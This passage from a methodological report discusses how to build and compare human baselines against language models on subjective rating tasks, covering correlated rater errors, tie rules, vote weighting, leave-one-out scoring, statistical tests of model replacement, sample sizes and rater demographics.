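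The formula fails because the workers often made mistakes on the same pairs. On 27 of the 100 pairs, most workers chose the tweet with fewer retweets. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on about six pairs. Perhaps many workers liked a friendly tone that did little to spread a tweet, or none of them knew what an author's followers cared about.

An invented example shows how a few misleading pairs limit the accuracy of a majority vote. Suppose that 72% of workers are right on each of 73 pairs, but only 36% are right on each of the other 27. The average worker then scores 62%, as in the study.

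| Raters per pair | Majority if errors are independent | Majority with 27 misleading pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 62% |
| 5 | 72% | 70% |
| 39 | 94% | 74% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 73% |

With more raters, the majority is less likely to be right by luck on a misleading pair, so the score falls slightly at the end. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that, as the number of voters grows without limit, the majority's error rate approaches the share of cases in which shared circumstances make each voter more likely to be wrong than right.

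Raters' answers can resemble each other even if the raters never talk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists shared evidence, concepts and surroundings among the common causes of such similarity between separate votes. For jokes, common causes could include knowing the same comedians or not knowing the forum's running jokes. Raters of similar age or background may have more of these in common. Recruiting another hundred people from the same pool further reduces random error but not the pool's common bias.

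A standard measure of the overlap is the effective number of votes, *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*), where *n* is the number of raters and *r* is the average correlation between two raters' errors. If *r* is 0.1, 39 raters are worth about eight independent ones and 1,000 are worth about ten. A group of any size is worth at most 1/*r* independent raters. The effective number describes how much the vote share varies by chance, so it does not show whether the majority is right.

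Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this measure to nine language models that classified whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The reference label was the most common answer among 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which gives 2.2 effective votes. If the errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been about 94% accurate, but the panel scored 72.0%, almost the same as its best member (71.8%). All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. People's answers overlapped less, and by a rough estimate ten of them were worth four to six independent votes, depending on the dataset.

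High agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026) compared how language models and Mechanical Turk workers labelled election posts for categories such as satire and hate speech. The models agreed with each other more than the workers did (average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.70 versus 0.62), but models that share misconceptions would also agree. Both figures come from the combinations of models or answers that agreed best, so a typical panel would probably agree less.

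Experts can share misconceptions too. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026) asked 15 people with at least two years' experience of testing web pages to predict which of two versions had won in each of 50 real experiments. They were right 48.5% of the time, and their majority was right on 24 of the 50. Yet pairs of them agreed well above chance, with an average kappa of 0.53, and the 15 experts were equivalent to only 1.8 independent votes. The experiment was small and run by a company that sells automated predictions of this kind, so the exact accuracy is uncertain, but it shows how people can agree on a wrong theory of what works.

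Agreement was a better sign of a correct answer in the tweet study. When at least 80% of the judgements on a pair agreed, the majority was right more than 90% of the time, but fewer than a third of the pairs reached that level. Apparently, the workers' shared beliefs about tweets were often correct, unlike the experts' beliefs about web pages.

All of these studies treat one answer as correct. If raters say which joke they themselves find funnier, a larger group gives a more precise estimate of the rater pool's favourite, which may not be the forum's favourite or the better joke.

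### Ties and even panels

An odd number of raters can't tie when there are two options, but an even number can. Four independent raters who are each right 62% of the time will split two against two on a third of the pairs. The human score then depends heavily on how researchers handle the ties:

| Rule for ties | Majority-vote accuracy |
|---|---|
| Count as wrong | 51% |
| Toss a coin, or give half a point | 68% |
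| Drop the tied pairs | 76% |
| Count as right | 84% |

Giving half a point is the fairest of these rules, because a tied group has no preference. It also makes a panel of four exactly as accurate as a panel of three, so the fourth rater doesn't improve the majority-vote score but still helps to show how much people disagree. Dropping tied pairs removes items that divided the raters, and researchers who do this have to score the model on the same remaining pairs.

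With more than two options, even a panel with an odd number of raters can tie, for example if five raters split 2–2–1. *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of GPT-4 in Annotating Emotion Appraisal Ratings* (2025) studied groups of five readers who guessed how writers had rated their own emotional experiences. Voting reduced the readers' typical error from 1.57 points on the rating scale to 0.99. Breaking ties in favour of the more confident readers gave no lower error than breaking them at random. A half-point rule or a coin toss avoids giving raters extra influence just because they sound confident.

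### Weighting votes by estimated reliability

A majority vote gives a careful rater and one who clicks at random the same influence. In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a way to weight raters differently even when nobody knows the right answers. Their method starts with provisional labels, often taken from the majority vote, and estimates how often each rater gives each answer when a given label is correct. It then uses these error rates to recalculate the probability of every label, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

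*Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) gives the central calculation for two language models acting as raters. A label's probability is proportional to how common the label is, multiplied by each rater's probability of giving the observed answer if that label were correct. Multiplying the raters' probabilities assumes that their errors are independent for a given correct label.

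If two options are equally common and a rater has the same accuracy *a* on both, the rater's vote gets a weight of ln(*a* / (1 − *a*)). A rater who is right 90% of the time gets 2.20 and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so one 90% rater can outvote five 60% raters.

Dawid and Skene's method works well when there is a right answer and its assumptions hold. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated a pool of five expert and seven mediocre raters sorting products into categories. With three raters per product, the method recovered 88.7% of the true labels, compared with 85.4% for the majority vote. On Kohli's panel of models, whose errors overlapped, it scored 70.7%, a little below the majority vote, and its largest gain on any of the four datasets was less than one point.

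On subjective items, the method can mistake an unusual taste for poor quality, because it infers reliability from agreement with an emerging consensus. Take the earlier example of 100 raters, of whom 70 shared most of the forum's taste, 20 read carefully but liked different jokes, and 10 clicked at random. If the consensus follows the forum's labels, the simplified formula gives these weights:

| Raters | Agreement with the consensus | Weight of each vote |
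|---|---|---|
| Share the forum's taste | 70% | 0.85 |
| Attentive, with different tastes | 45% | −0.20 |
| Click at random | 50% | 0 |

The method gives careful readers with different tastes less weight than random clickers. Their weight is negative, so when one of them prefers the muffler joke, the method counts that as slight evidence for the Fibonacci joke. Other weighting schemes may set a minimum of zero, but they still let the largest group decide what counts as reliable.

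*Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment and Sample Weighting for Knowledge-Based Misinformation Detection* (2024) measures a rater's reliability by combining their agreement with other raters and their agreement with their own earlier answers. Agreement with their own answers suits jokes better, since somebody with a rare sense of humour can still be consistent. Agreement with other raters has the same problem as Dawid and Skene's method, and repeating the calculation with weighted raters can make that problem worse.

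For tasks such as labelling hate speech, *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) suggests giving minority opinions more influence, for example by assigning higher quality scores to raters who are more sensitive to offensive language or who belong to a minority group. This may be reasonable if the aim is to protect the people a remark targets, but the higher weights then reflect a decision about whose judgement should count, and researchers should report that decision. For an ordinary human baseline on jokes, equal weights are easier to defend, once researchers have removed careless raters using checks that do not depend on taste.

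### Keeping the whole vote

A majority vote turns a 3–2 split and a 5–0 vote into the same label. A model that chooses the less popular joke loses one point either way, even though two of the five raters made the same choice in the first case and none did in the second.

Suppose that five raters were unanimous on 50 joke pairs and split 3–2 on another 50. Two models each match the majority label on 90 of the 100 pairs. Model A's ten misses are all on split pairs, and model B's are all on unanimous pairs. Both score 90%, but model A is closer to what the raters said. If researchers instead count how often each model agrees with an individual rater, model A scores 78% and model B 70%, out of a possible 80%.

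Unanimous votes can be uncommon. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people rated each turn of a conversation, and all five agreed on only about 25% of turns. A model that judged the same turns scored 0.755 when the winning rating had two of the five votes and 0.80 when it had three or four. The paper describes the model's performance as heavily correlated with human agreement, which seems too strong for such a small difference. Still, a single label per turn would have hidden the difference.

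Researchers can avoid this loss by keeping the number of votes for each option. They can then compare the human split with a model's stated probabilities, or with its answers when asked the same question many times, using the measures of distance between distributions that Ying and colleagues recommend. A model that gives the Fibonacci joke a probability of 60% would score well if raters preferred that joke 3–2, and poorly if they preferred it 5–0.

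However, five votes are too few to measure a population's split precisely. Random clicking also pulls the split towards 50–50 and can look like a real difference in taste. Tedeschi and colleagues recommend publishing each person's answers, which would also let other researchers check for random clicking.

### Predicting popularity since 2014

Later studies suggest that people still find it hard to predict popularity from wording, and that models do better when they train on an audience's past behaviour. *LOLA* (2024) used experiments from the news site Upworthy, which showed random groups of readers different headlines for the same article. In a survey, people who tried to pick the more engaging headline did not do significantly better than chance. GPT-4 found the best headline in 38% to 40% of tests, compared with 33% for guessing, while a small model trained on past tests found it in 46.9%.

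Hu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap on Reddit. *The Influence of Text Variation on User Engagement in Cross-Platform Content Sharing* compared posts that shared similar YouTube videos under different titles. GPT-4o was only slightly better than chance at predicting which post would be more popular. BERT, a much older and smaller model, reached 74% after training on such pairs.

*Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (Jung and An, 2026) tested newer models on 2,892 pairs of Upworthy headlines, taking from each experiment the two headlines whose click rates differed most clearly. Without special training, Claude Opus 5.5 picked the headline with the higher click rate in 72.1% of pairs. An 8-billion-parameter model did so in only 53.7% when asked which headline it would click, but in 86.5% after training on readers' clicks. Before training, it favoured headlines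 phrased as questions, which attracted fewer clicks.

Jung and An also cite a closer parallel to the tweet study, in which models predicted which of two tweets from the same brand got more likes. After seeing ten examples, GPT-4o was right on 60% to 62% of the pairs, about the same as the average worker in 2014. A smaller model trained on such data reached 76% to 81%. The tweets and the measure of popularity differed, so the comparison is only rough.

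Training on the same audience isn't always necessary. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026), people and models predicted which of 30 technology projects would raise the most money on Kickstarter while fundraising was still under way, so nobody could look up the result. The people were 346 managers recruited through Prolific and three investors with business degrees. Human rankings correlated with the final ranking at 0.04 to 0.45, compared with 0.74 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which put about 79% of pairs of projects in the right order. Neither pooling the human forecasts nor combining them with the models' forecasts produced a better ranking than the best model's.

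Opus 5.5 scored 72.1% on headlines, close to the 73% that a majority of crowdworkers reached on tweets in 2014, but the items differ too much to conclude that the two perform equally well. Jung and An did not ask people to judge their headline pairs, so we don't know whether the model would beat an average reader, a majority of 39 people, or both.

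## Comparing the human score with the model's score

Suppose people score 66% on a set of joke pairs and a model scores 72%. To tell whether the model is ahead, we need to know whether it had the same task as the people, and how much either score would change with other jokes or other raters.

### What has to match

| What to match | How a comparison on joke pairs can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Items | The model judges 2,000 pairs, people judge 100, and those 100 are harder |
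| Information | The model sees ten labelled examples first, and the raters see none |
| Question | The model predicts upvotes, while the raters give their own taste |
| Answer format | The raters have to choose a joke, but the model may answer "equally funny" |
| Order | The raters see the jokes in random order, while the model always sees the more popular one first |
| Answers combined | The model's answer is the majority of five runs, while each rater answers once |

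Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) addressed several of these conditions in *HumanAgencyBench*, which tests whether AI assistants support people's control over their own lives, for example by asking clarifying questions or leaving important decisions to the user. The judge, OpenAI's o3, starts each response at ten points and deducts points for each fault, such as seven for giving the full solution to a student who asked only for guidance. For comparison, 468 Prolific workers assessed 900 of the responses, with about five workers per response. The researchers kept the workers' materials as close as possible to the model's and had workers explain the faults they found. They also shuffled the list of deductions and found that o3's scores changed little (an alpha of 0.896 between versions).

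A study can easily ask humans and the model different questions. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o mini with users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site. The users had rated films for themselves, but the model was told to rate a list of films as "an average movie watcher", which is closer to predicting other people's ratings. That instruction probably helps a model fit in with a group.

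Combining answers also helps models. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could replace a human rater on 20 datasets. Models passed in 37% of cases with one plain prompt and in 41% when the researchers took the majority answer from three prompts. A comparison with a typical individual should therefore use one answer from the model, and a comparison with a majority vote of five people should use the majority answer from five. Even then the comparison is not quite equal, because five answers from one model usually resemble each other more than answers from five people do.

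### Leaving a rater's own answer out

Researchers can score raters and models in the same way when the reference labels come from forum votes. But often the labels come from the same raters who are being scored, so each rater's own answer affects which label counts as correct.

Suppose that five raters choose at random between the two jokes in each pair, and their majority vote becomes the label. Each rater will match the label 69% of the time. The other four raters split evenly on 37.5% of the pairs, so the rater's own vote decides the label, and the rater matches half of the remaining labels by chance. A model that also guesses scores 50%, so it appears to be 19 points worse than the raters, although they were guessing too.

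Leave-one-out scoring fixes this. Researchers score each rater against the consensus of the other four, with half a point for a tie, which lowers the random clickers' score to 50%. They then score the model against each of the same four-rater consensuses and average the results. Scoring the model against all five raters would give it a slight advantage, because an average of five people is less noisy than an average of four.

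### Why a typical answer beats most people

Leave-one-out scoring removes the raters' unfair advantage, but a model can still have a large advantage of its own. Suppose five people rate a joke 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for funniness, and a model rates it 3.

| Rater's answer | Average of the other four | Rater's error | Model's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 3.25 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
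| 4 | 2.75 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Average | | 1.5 | 0.3 |

The model's average error is a fifth of the raters', although nobody misjudged the joke. If the same people also disagree about the next hundred jokes, each of them will be far from the group's average on many jokes, while the model will be close to it on all of them. The model will then score better than nearly every individual, even though it is no better at judging humour.

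*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* proves that, on every item, a model that always gives the raters' majority answer, or their mean on a numerical scale, agrees with the remaining raters at least as well as the excluded rater does.

A model can sometimes come close to this without distinguishing good items from bad ones. People who rated the consistency of a set of machine-written summaries from 1 to 5 chose 5 in 89% of cases. An earlier version of the same paper reports that the small model Mistral-v3 also gave mostly fives. It did at least as well as the excluded rater 87% of the time, compared with about 45% for the other models, which chose 5 only about 30% of the time. Across all four qualities that people rated, Mistral's ratings had a correlation of only 0.12 with theirs.

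The model's advantage over a single rater is real and useful if the aim is to estimate a group's average opinion, because one model may then replace several raters. But it is poor evidence of better judgement, which would require the model to at least beat the average of several people's ratings.

### Three studies in which a model beat individuals

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Values?*, had 1,079 Americans read posts from the social network X and rate, from 0 to 6, how strongly each one expressed 19 values, such as caring, tradition and achievement. A typical post had six raters. On average, individuals' ratings were 1.113 points from the consensus, while those of a version of GPT-4o with extra training were 0.763 points from it.

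The human and model scores use different targets. According to the formula in the paper, each person's error is the distance from the average of the other raters, while the model's error is the distance from the average of all the raters, rounded to a whole number. Suppose that five of six people rate a post 0 for humility and the sixth rates it 2. The average, 0.33, rounds to 0, so a model that answers 0 has no error. Each person who answered 0 has an error of 0.4, because the other five ratings average 0.4, and the person who answered 2 has an error of 2, so the average human error is 0.67. If the model were scored against the same five-person averages, its average error would be 0.33, so half of the gap in this example comes from the difference in targets. On other posts, rounding will increase the model's error, and the published averages do not show the net effect.

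Epstein and colleagues also report rank correlations, which make a fairer comparison because each one starts from a single person's ratings of a post.

| One person's ratings compared with | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without extra training | 0.165 |
| Another person's ratings | 0.201 |
| The average of the other raters | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o with extra training | 0.294 |
| GPT-4o with extra training, adapted to that person | 0.334 |

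By this measure, the trained model's ratings agreed with people's about as well as the average rating of eight or more other people did, so the scoring alone doesn't explain its lead over individuals. But the model had been trained on the average ratings of 600 posts on which people agreed especially closely, and those raters had practised on four posts and taken a four-post test. Without the extra training, GPT-4o's ratings agreed with people's less than those of another person chosen at random.

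The adapted version used each person's answers to 25 further questions. Its higher correlation suggests that people disagreed partly because of stable differences in how they read posts, which a single typical answer doesn't capture.

Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, gave GPT-4o definitions of the values and two worked examples instead of extra training. On 4,562 posts from the same collection, its error was 0.95, 11% lower than the 1.07 for individuals, whereas the trained model's error was 31% lower. GPT-4o rated all 19 values at once, while people first rated broad groups of values and then rated the specific values only in groups they had marked as present.

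HumanAgencyBench shows the same pattern. The alpha between o3's scores and the workers' average was 0.583, while the alpha between each worker and the average of the others was 0.320. Here too the targets differed slightly, because o3 was compared with the average of about five workers and each worker with the average of about four. On a rough calculation that treats alpha as a correlation, the extra worker explains only about 0.03 of the 0.26 gap. By the same calculation, the average of about six new workers would have agreed with the original workers' average as well as o3 did.

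Sturgeon and colleagues take the result as support for the view that the model judges well compared with crowdworkers. They also looked through cases where people and the model disagreed, and tended to agree with the model's judgement. This informal check is better evidence of good judgement than the alphas, because a model that had only learned what most people say would also have high alphas.

### The alternative annotator test

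These three studies compared averages. A formal test can show whether a difference is larger than chance would produce, and forces researchers to state how much worse than a person a model may be. The alternative annotator test was designed for deciding whether a model can replace a human rater. It works as follows:

1. Leave out one rater.
2. For each item, find the share of the remaining raters who gave the same answer as the model, and the share who gave the same answer as the excluded rater. (Numerical ratings use the size of the error instead.)
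3. Award the item to whichever of the two has the higher share, or to both if they are equal.
4. Divide the awards by the number of items. This gives the model's advantage probability, *ρ*(model), and the rater's, *ρ*(rater).
5. Test the null hypothesis that *ρ*(model) ≤ *ρ*(rater) − *ε* against the alternative that *ρ*(model) > *ρ*(rater) − *ε*.
6. Repeat this for every rater, with a correction for the number of tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the raters.

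The allowance *ε* reflects the money and effort that using a model saves. The paper recommends 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.2 for experts. If the aim is to show that the model outperforms people, *ε* should be 0.

Suppose that on 100 joke pairs the model agrees with the remaining raters better than the excluded rater does on 25 pairs, equally well on 55 and less well on 20. Ties count for both, so *ρ*(model) is 0.80 and *ρ*(rater) is 0.75. The standard error of the difference is about 0.067. With *ε* at 0.1, the model is 0.15 above the threshold, or 2.2 standard errors, and wins against this rater (*p* ≈ 0.014). With *ε* at 0, it is 0.05 above, or 0.7 standard errors, which is well within chance. The same answers can therefore justify replacing a crowdworker with the model without showing that the model is better.

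The choice of *ε* can determine whether a model passes. In an analysis of four models on ten datasets, nearly all the models passed on nearly every dataset when *ε* was above 0.3, and they failed on all but one dataset when it was below 0.05. Researchers should fix the value before they see the results.

The test needs at least three identifiable raters, and the paper suggests 50 to 100 items. With *ε* at 0.1, models typically needed 100 to 150 items to pass. Each rater must also judge at least 30 items for the usual *t*-test, which rules out a baseline in which 200 people judge ten pairs each.

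Even a good model will tend to fail when the remaining raters strongly disagree with one another, because it is then largely luck whether the model or the excluded rater agrees with them better. The paper suggests that such a failure can be a sign of unclear guidelines or unsuitable raters, though with jokes it may only mean that tastes differ.

### Testing for equivalence

He and colleagues tested whether a model can take one person's place in a group without changing how much the group agrees. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 − *D*(observed) / *D*(expected), where *D*(observed) is the disagreement between raters and *D*(expected) is the disagreement that chance would produce. Their procedure has four steps:

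1. Divide the raters into two groups who judge the same items, and calculate each group's alpha. A fixed fraction of the difference, such as half, becomes the margin Δ.
2. Replace one person in the first group with the model and recalculate alpha. Do this for each person in turn.
3. Repeat the calculation on several hundred random samples of the items, using the same samples for the human group and the mixed groups, and average the alphas.
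4. Test the null hypothesis that the two averages differ by more than Δ. To reject it, the data must rule out both a fall and a rise larger than Δ.

The procedure needs at least 80 items, each judged by at least two people from each group. He and colleagues tried it on film ratings from MovieLens and on crowdworkers' judgements of whether statements about COVID-19 were true, from the PolitiFact dataset. As a control, they replaced people's answers with random ones.

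| | MovieLens | PolitiFact |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha of the human group | 0.199 | 0.098 |
| Alpha with the model | 0.199 | 0.100 |
| Alpha with random answers | 0.164 | 0.090 |
| Average margin Δ | 0.025 | 0.034 |
| Larger of the two *p*-values | 0.004 | 0.155 |
| Result for the model | Passed | Failed |

The model failed on PolitiFact although it left alpha almost unchanged. He and colleagues point to the small margin and high variability, and suggest that checking facts is harder for a model than imitating film tastes. But the failure is weak evidence about the model, because the PolitiFact group had 43 people and replacing one of them could hardly change alpha, whatever answers the replacement gave. Even random answers lowered alpha by only 0.008, far less than the average margin. They might have passed if the margin had been stable, but it varied widely between repetitions, with a standard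 deviation of 0.030.

Taking the margin from two human groups is sensible because it bases the margin on differences that people already show. But two groups can have nearly the same alpha by chance, which leaves a margin close to zero that almost no model could meet. The *p*-values are also calculated as if every random sample of the items were a new observation, so drawing more samples can lower them even when nobody has collected more answers.

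An equivalence test also fails a model that makes the group agree more. That is right if the model is supposed to reproduce human variation, but wrong if researchers want the best estimate of the average opinion.

### A test for scattered answers

Omar and colleagues designed a test for data in which different people judge different items. It needs at least three human answers per item, which can come from any annotators. The test repeatedly resamples the items, draws three human answers for each, replaces one of them with the model's, and compares alpha before and after the replacement. The null hypothesis is that the replacement lowers alpha by at least the margin, which is 10% of the human disagreement (1 − alpha). For example, if the human alpha is 0.28, the margin is 0.072. The model passes if alpha falls by less than the margin in at least 95% of the resamples.

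Models passed the test in 95 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, using the best prompt for each, and about 100 items were often enough to run it. One dataset of pictures had known correct answers. On that dataset, nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test works when questions have correct answers, but weaker evidence that it works for matters of taste.

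In 49 of the 71 passes with the default prompt, agreement rose when the model replaced a person. Omar and colleagues take this as a sign that the model may be a better choice than another rater from the same pool. A model that gives typical answers would also produce this result. For researchers who want to preserve the differences between people, they offer an equivalence version.

The margin is too wide when people hardly agree. If random answers replace one of three raters, only one of the three pairs of raters still agrees beyond chance, so alpha falls to about a third of its original value. That drop is smaller than the margin whenever the human alpha is below about 0.13. In Omar and colleagues' simulations, a random model began to pass once the human alpha was below 0.1, and they recommend using the test only when it is at least 0.2. The decisions about company rules in GAIN have an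 alpha of 0.11, which is too low for the test.

### How many items a six-point gap needs

The invented scores of 66% and 72% can show how much chance matters. Suppose that each comes from 100 items, with one answer per item, and that people and the model judged different items. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.66 × 0.34 / 100 + 0.72 × 0.28 / 100) = 6.5 points

so the 95% confidence interval for the model's lead runs from −7 to +19 points. If people and the model were equally good, a gap of six points or more in either direction would still appear in about 36% of such studies.

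A six-point gap would need about 450 items on each side to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Even then, a study would miss a true six-point gap about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about 930 items on each side.

Giving both sides the same items is cheaper. Some joke pairs are hard for everyone, and their difficulty cancels out when we compare the two answers to each pair. Suppose that the results on 100 shared pairs are:

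| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Human answer right | 58 | 8 |
| Human answer wrong | 14 | 20 |

The scores are still 66% and 72%, but only the 22 pairs that either the human or the model alone got right affect the difference. Its standard error falls to 4.7 points, and the interval runs from −3 to +15. The gap could still be due to chance, but a gap this size would now be significant with about 230 shared pairs. The reduction in sample size depends on how often people and the model are right on the same pairs. If their successes were unrelated, a paired comparison would need almost as many pairs as an unpaired one.

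### Resampling both raters and items

These intervals account only for the uncertainty from the choice of jokes. If 20 raters judge the same 100 pairs and their accuracies have a standard deviation of 8 points, as in the earlier example on sample sizes, the choice of raters alone adds 1.8 points of standard error (8 / √20). Resampling only the items omits this error, so the interval is too narrow for a claim about people in general.

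A bootstrap can include the sampling variation from both the pairs and the raters. The researcher draws 100 pairs at random, with replacement, from the original 100, so some appear several times and others not at all, and draws 20 raters from the original 20 in the same way. If a rater is drawn twice and a pair three times, that rater's answer on that pair counts six times (2 × 3). The researcher then calculates the human score and the model's score on the resampled pairs and records the difference. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences gives an approximate 95% confidence interval.

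If the raters also supply the labels, the consensus has to be recalculated for each resample. A rater who was drawn twice must not count as one of the "others", because that rater's own answer would then help determine the label it is scored against.

Omar and colleagues' test resamples items and the answers within each item but does not account for who gave which answer, so it can be used on the many datasets that lack rater identities. However, it may overstate the certainty of the result if a few people with consistent tastes supplied most of the answers.

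### Results on disputed items

An overall score can hide a difference between items people agree on and items they don't. Ruiz and colleagues compared models separately on the two kinds of task, using 300 posts that TikTok had removed. People had answered five questions about each post. They agreed well on whether a post was political (alpha of 0.81) and whether it concerned the 2024 election in Saxony (0.74). They agreed less on whether it was intolerant (0.48) and on two questions about entertainment (0.55 and 0.38).

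On the questions with high agreement, Ruiz and colleagues compared the models with the majority answer. On the disputed ones, they used measures such as the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between the share of people who answered yes and the share of a model's runs that did. If three out of five people call a post intolerant and the model does so in every run, the squared difference is (1 − 0.6)², or 0.16.

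| Model | Saxony election: F1 (higher is better) | Intolerance: Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.76 | 0.17 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.74 | 0.31 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 7B | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 72B | 0.84 | 0.20 |

The larger Qwen model was far better at recognising posts about the election but worse at matching how people divided over intolerance. Ruiz and colleagues conclude that benchmarks with only consensus labels can overstate what models can do in subjective areas. This may be because training models to follow instructions makes them more confident, which helps when people agree and hurts when they are divided.

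The evidence is only suggestive. The larger Qwen model did slightly better than the smaller one on both entertainment questions, so the reversal depends mostly on intolerance. The split also separated whole questions, so the subject changed along with the level of agreement. F1 and Brier scores are not on a common scale. Omar and colleagues found that models could pass or fail at any level of human agreement. For example, on a dataset about loneliness, people had an alpha of 0.90, but no model passed with the default prompt.

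Researchers could make a cleaner comparison by asking a single question, such as which of two jokes is funnier, grouping the pairs by how much raters agree, and scoring people and models the same way within each group. The human score should come from different raters than those used to group the pairs. If researchers keep only pairs on which at least four of five raters agreed, those five will match their own majority at least 80% of the time, whatever the jokes are like. A second set of raters would show how much of that agreement extends to new people.

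## How raters' age and other demographics change the baseline

A human score is an average over all its raters. If younger and older raters match the labels at different rates, the score depends on how many of each took part.

### How the age mix changes the score

A pool's mean individual accuracy is the sum of each group's accuracy multiplied by its share of the pool:

*A* = *s*₁ × *a*₁ + *s*₂ × *a*₂ + …

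where *s* is a group's share and *a* its accuracy. Suppose that raters under 35 match a forum's labels on 74% of joke pairs and raters over 55 match them on 62%. Two research teams recruit only from these two age groups, ask the same question about the same pairs, and test a model that scores 69%.

| Share of raters under 35 | Calculation | Human score | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.8 × 74 + 0.2 × 62 | 71.6% | 2.6 points behind |
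| 30% | 0.3 × 74 + 0.7 × 62 | 65.6% | 3.4 points ahead |

The two teams reached opposite conclusions, even though raters of the same age did equally well in both studies. The human score equals the model's when 58% of the raters are under 35.

The difference between two pools' human scores is the accuracy gap between the groups multiplied by the difference in their shares, here 12 × 0.5, or six points. In the two video tasks that Soprano and colleagues ran on the same day, people over 50 made up 22.5% and 35% of the workers. If the over-50s had been 12 points less accurate than everyone else, this difference in shares would have changed the human score by 1.5 points. If they had been two points less accurate, it would have changed the score by a quarter of a point.

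### Correcting the mix after the fact

Researchers can correct a known imbalance with post-stratification. They calculate each group's score separately, then average the scores, weighting each by the group's share of the target population. If half of the target population is under 35 and half is over 55, both teams get 68% and agree that the model is one point ahead. To estimate how members of r/Jokes would score, researchers would weight by the forum's age profile instead.

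The method needs enough raters in every group. Suppose that 200 people judge ten pairs each, that their scores within each age group have a standard deviation of 17 percentage points, and that the researchers give the two groups equal weight:

| Raters under 35 | Raters over 55 | Margin of error on the weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | ±2.4 points |
| 160 | 40 | ±2.9 points |
| 195 | 5 | ±7.5 points |

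These margins don't include the uncertainty from the choice of jokes. In the last row, five people determine half of the score, so one careless or unusual rater can change it by several points. In the kidney study by Telukunta and colleagues, each of the five or so participants over 60 would have needed a weight of almost four for their age group to match its census share.

Neither quotas nor post-stratification can make a platform's older raters typical of their age group, and post-stratification can't represent a group that has no raters.

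Correcting for several characteristics at once quickly makes the groups too small. Three age bands, four ethnic groups, two sexes and two levels of education give 48 combinations, so 200 raters would leave about four in each. HUMAINE, a ranking of chatbots based on people's preferences, deals with this through partial pooling (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*). Its statistical model gives each chatbot a general skill score and adds adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics. If age groups differ little in the data, the model shrinks all the age adjustments towards zero, so a few unusual raters have less influence.

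### Why majority votes need a different correction

Researchers can reweight mean individual accuracy in this way because it is a weighted sum of the groups' scores, but the accuracy of a majority vote isn't. Suppose that on one joke pair, 80% of younger raters and 30% of older raters match the label. A large panel of younger people will get the pair right and a large panel of older people will get it wrong, so averaging their scores gives 50%. But a large panel split evenly between the two groups will get the pair right, because about 55% of its members will match the label.

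Researchers therefore have to weight the votes on each pair before finding the majority. This requires raters from every group on every pair, which few baselines have. If 20% of the raters are over 55 and five people judge each pair, about a third of the pairs will have no rater over 55.

### When a difference in ratings changes accuracy

Much of the research on raters' demographics compares the ratings that groups give rather than their accuracy (how often they match a reference label), but only a difference in accuracy enters the formula directly.

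Suppose older raters score every comment 0.3 points higher for offensiveness than younger raters do, on a scale from 1 to 5. If the task is to pick the more offensive of two comments, this makes no difference because both scores rise equally. If the task is to decide whether a comment is offensive, and an average of 3 or more counts as offensive, a comment that younger raters score at 2.8 crosses the threshold when older raters score it at 3.1. Whether this raises or lowers the older raters' baseline depends on how strict the people who supplied the labels were.

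A difference in average ratings between groups of raters is a reason to check whether their accuracy also differs. We can't infer from the averages alone how large any difference in accuracy is, or which group is more accurate.

### Older raters and offensive comments

*When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) presents POPQUORN, a dataset that includes 13,036 ratings of how offensive 1,500 Reddit comments are. The ratings came from 262 people recruited through Prolific to match the US population in sex, age and race. Each person rated about 50 comments from 1 ("not offensive at all") to 5 ("very offensive"). The table compares each age group's ratings with those of people aged 18 to 25, adjusted for gender, race, education and the comment itself.

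| Age | Difference in offensiveness rating |
|---|---|
| 25–29 | −0.19 |
| 30–34 | −0.17 |
| 35–39 | −0.14 |
| 40–44 | −0.04 |
| 45–49 | −0.09 |
| 50–54 | −0.14 |
| 55–59 | 0.00 |
| 60–64 | +0.31 |
| Over 65 | +0.12 |

People over 60 gave the highest ratings. Pei and Jurgens suggest that they may be more sensitive to offensive language or less used to the way people write on Reddit. But the ratings jump at 60 and fall again after 65 instead of rising steadily with age, so a few unusually strict raters aged 60–64 could also explain the pattern.

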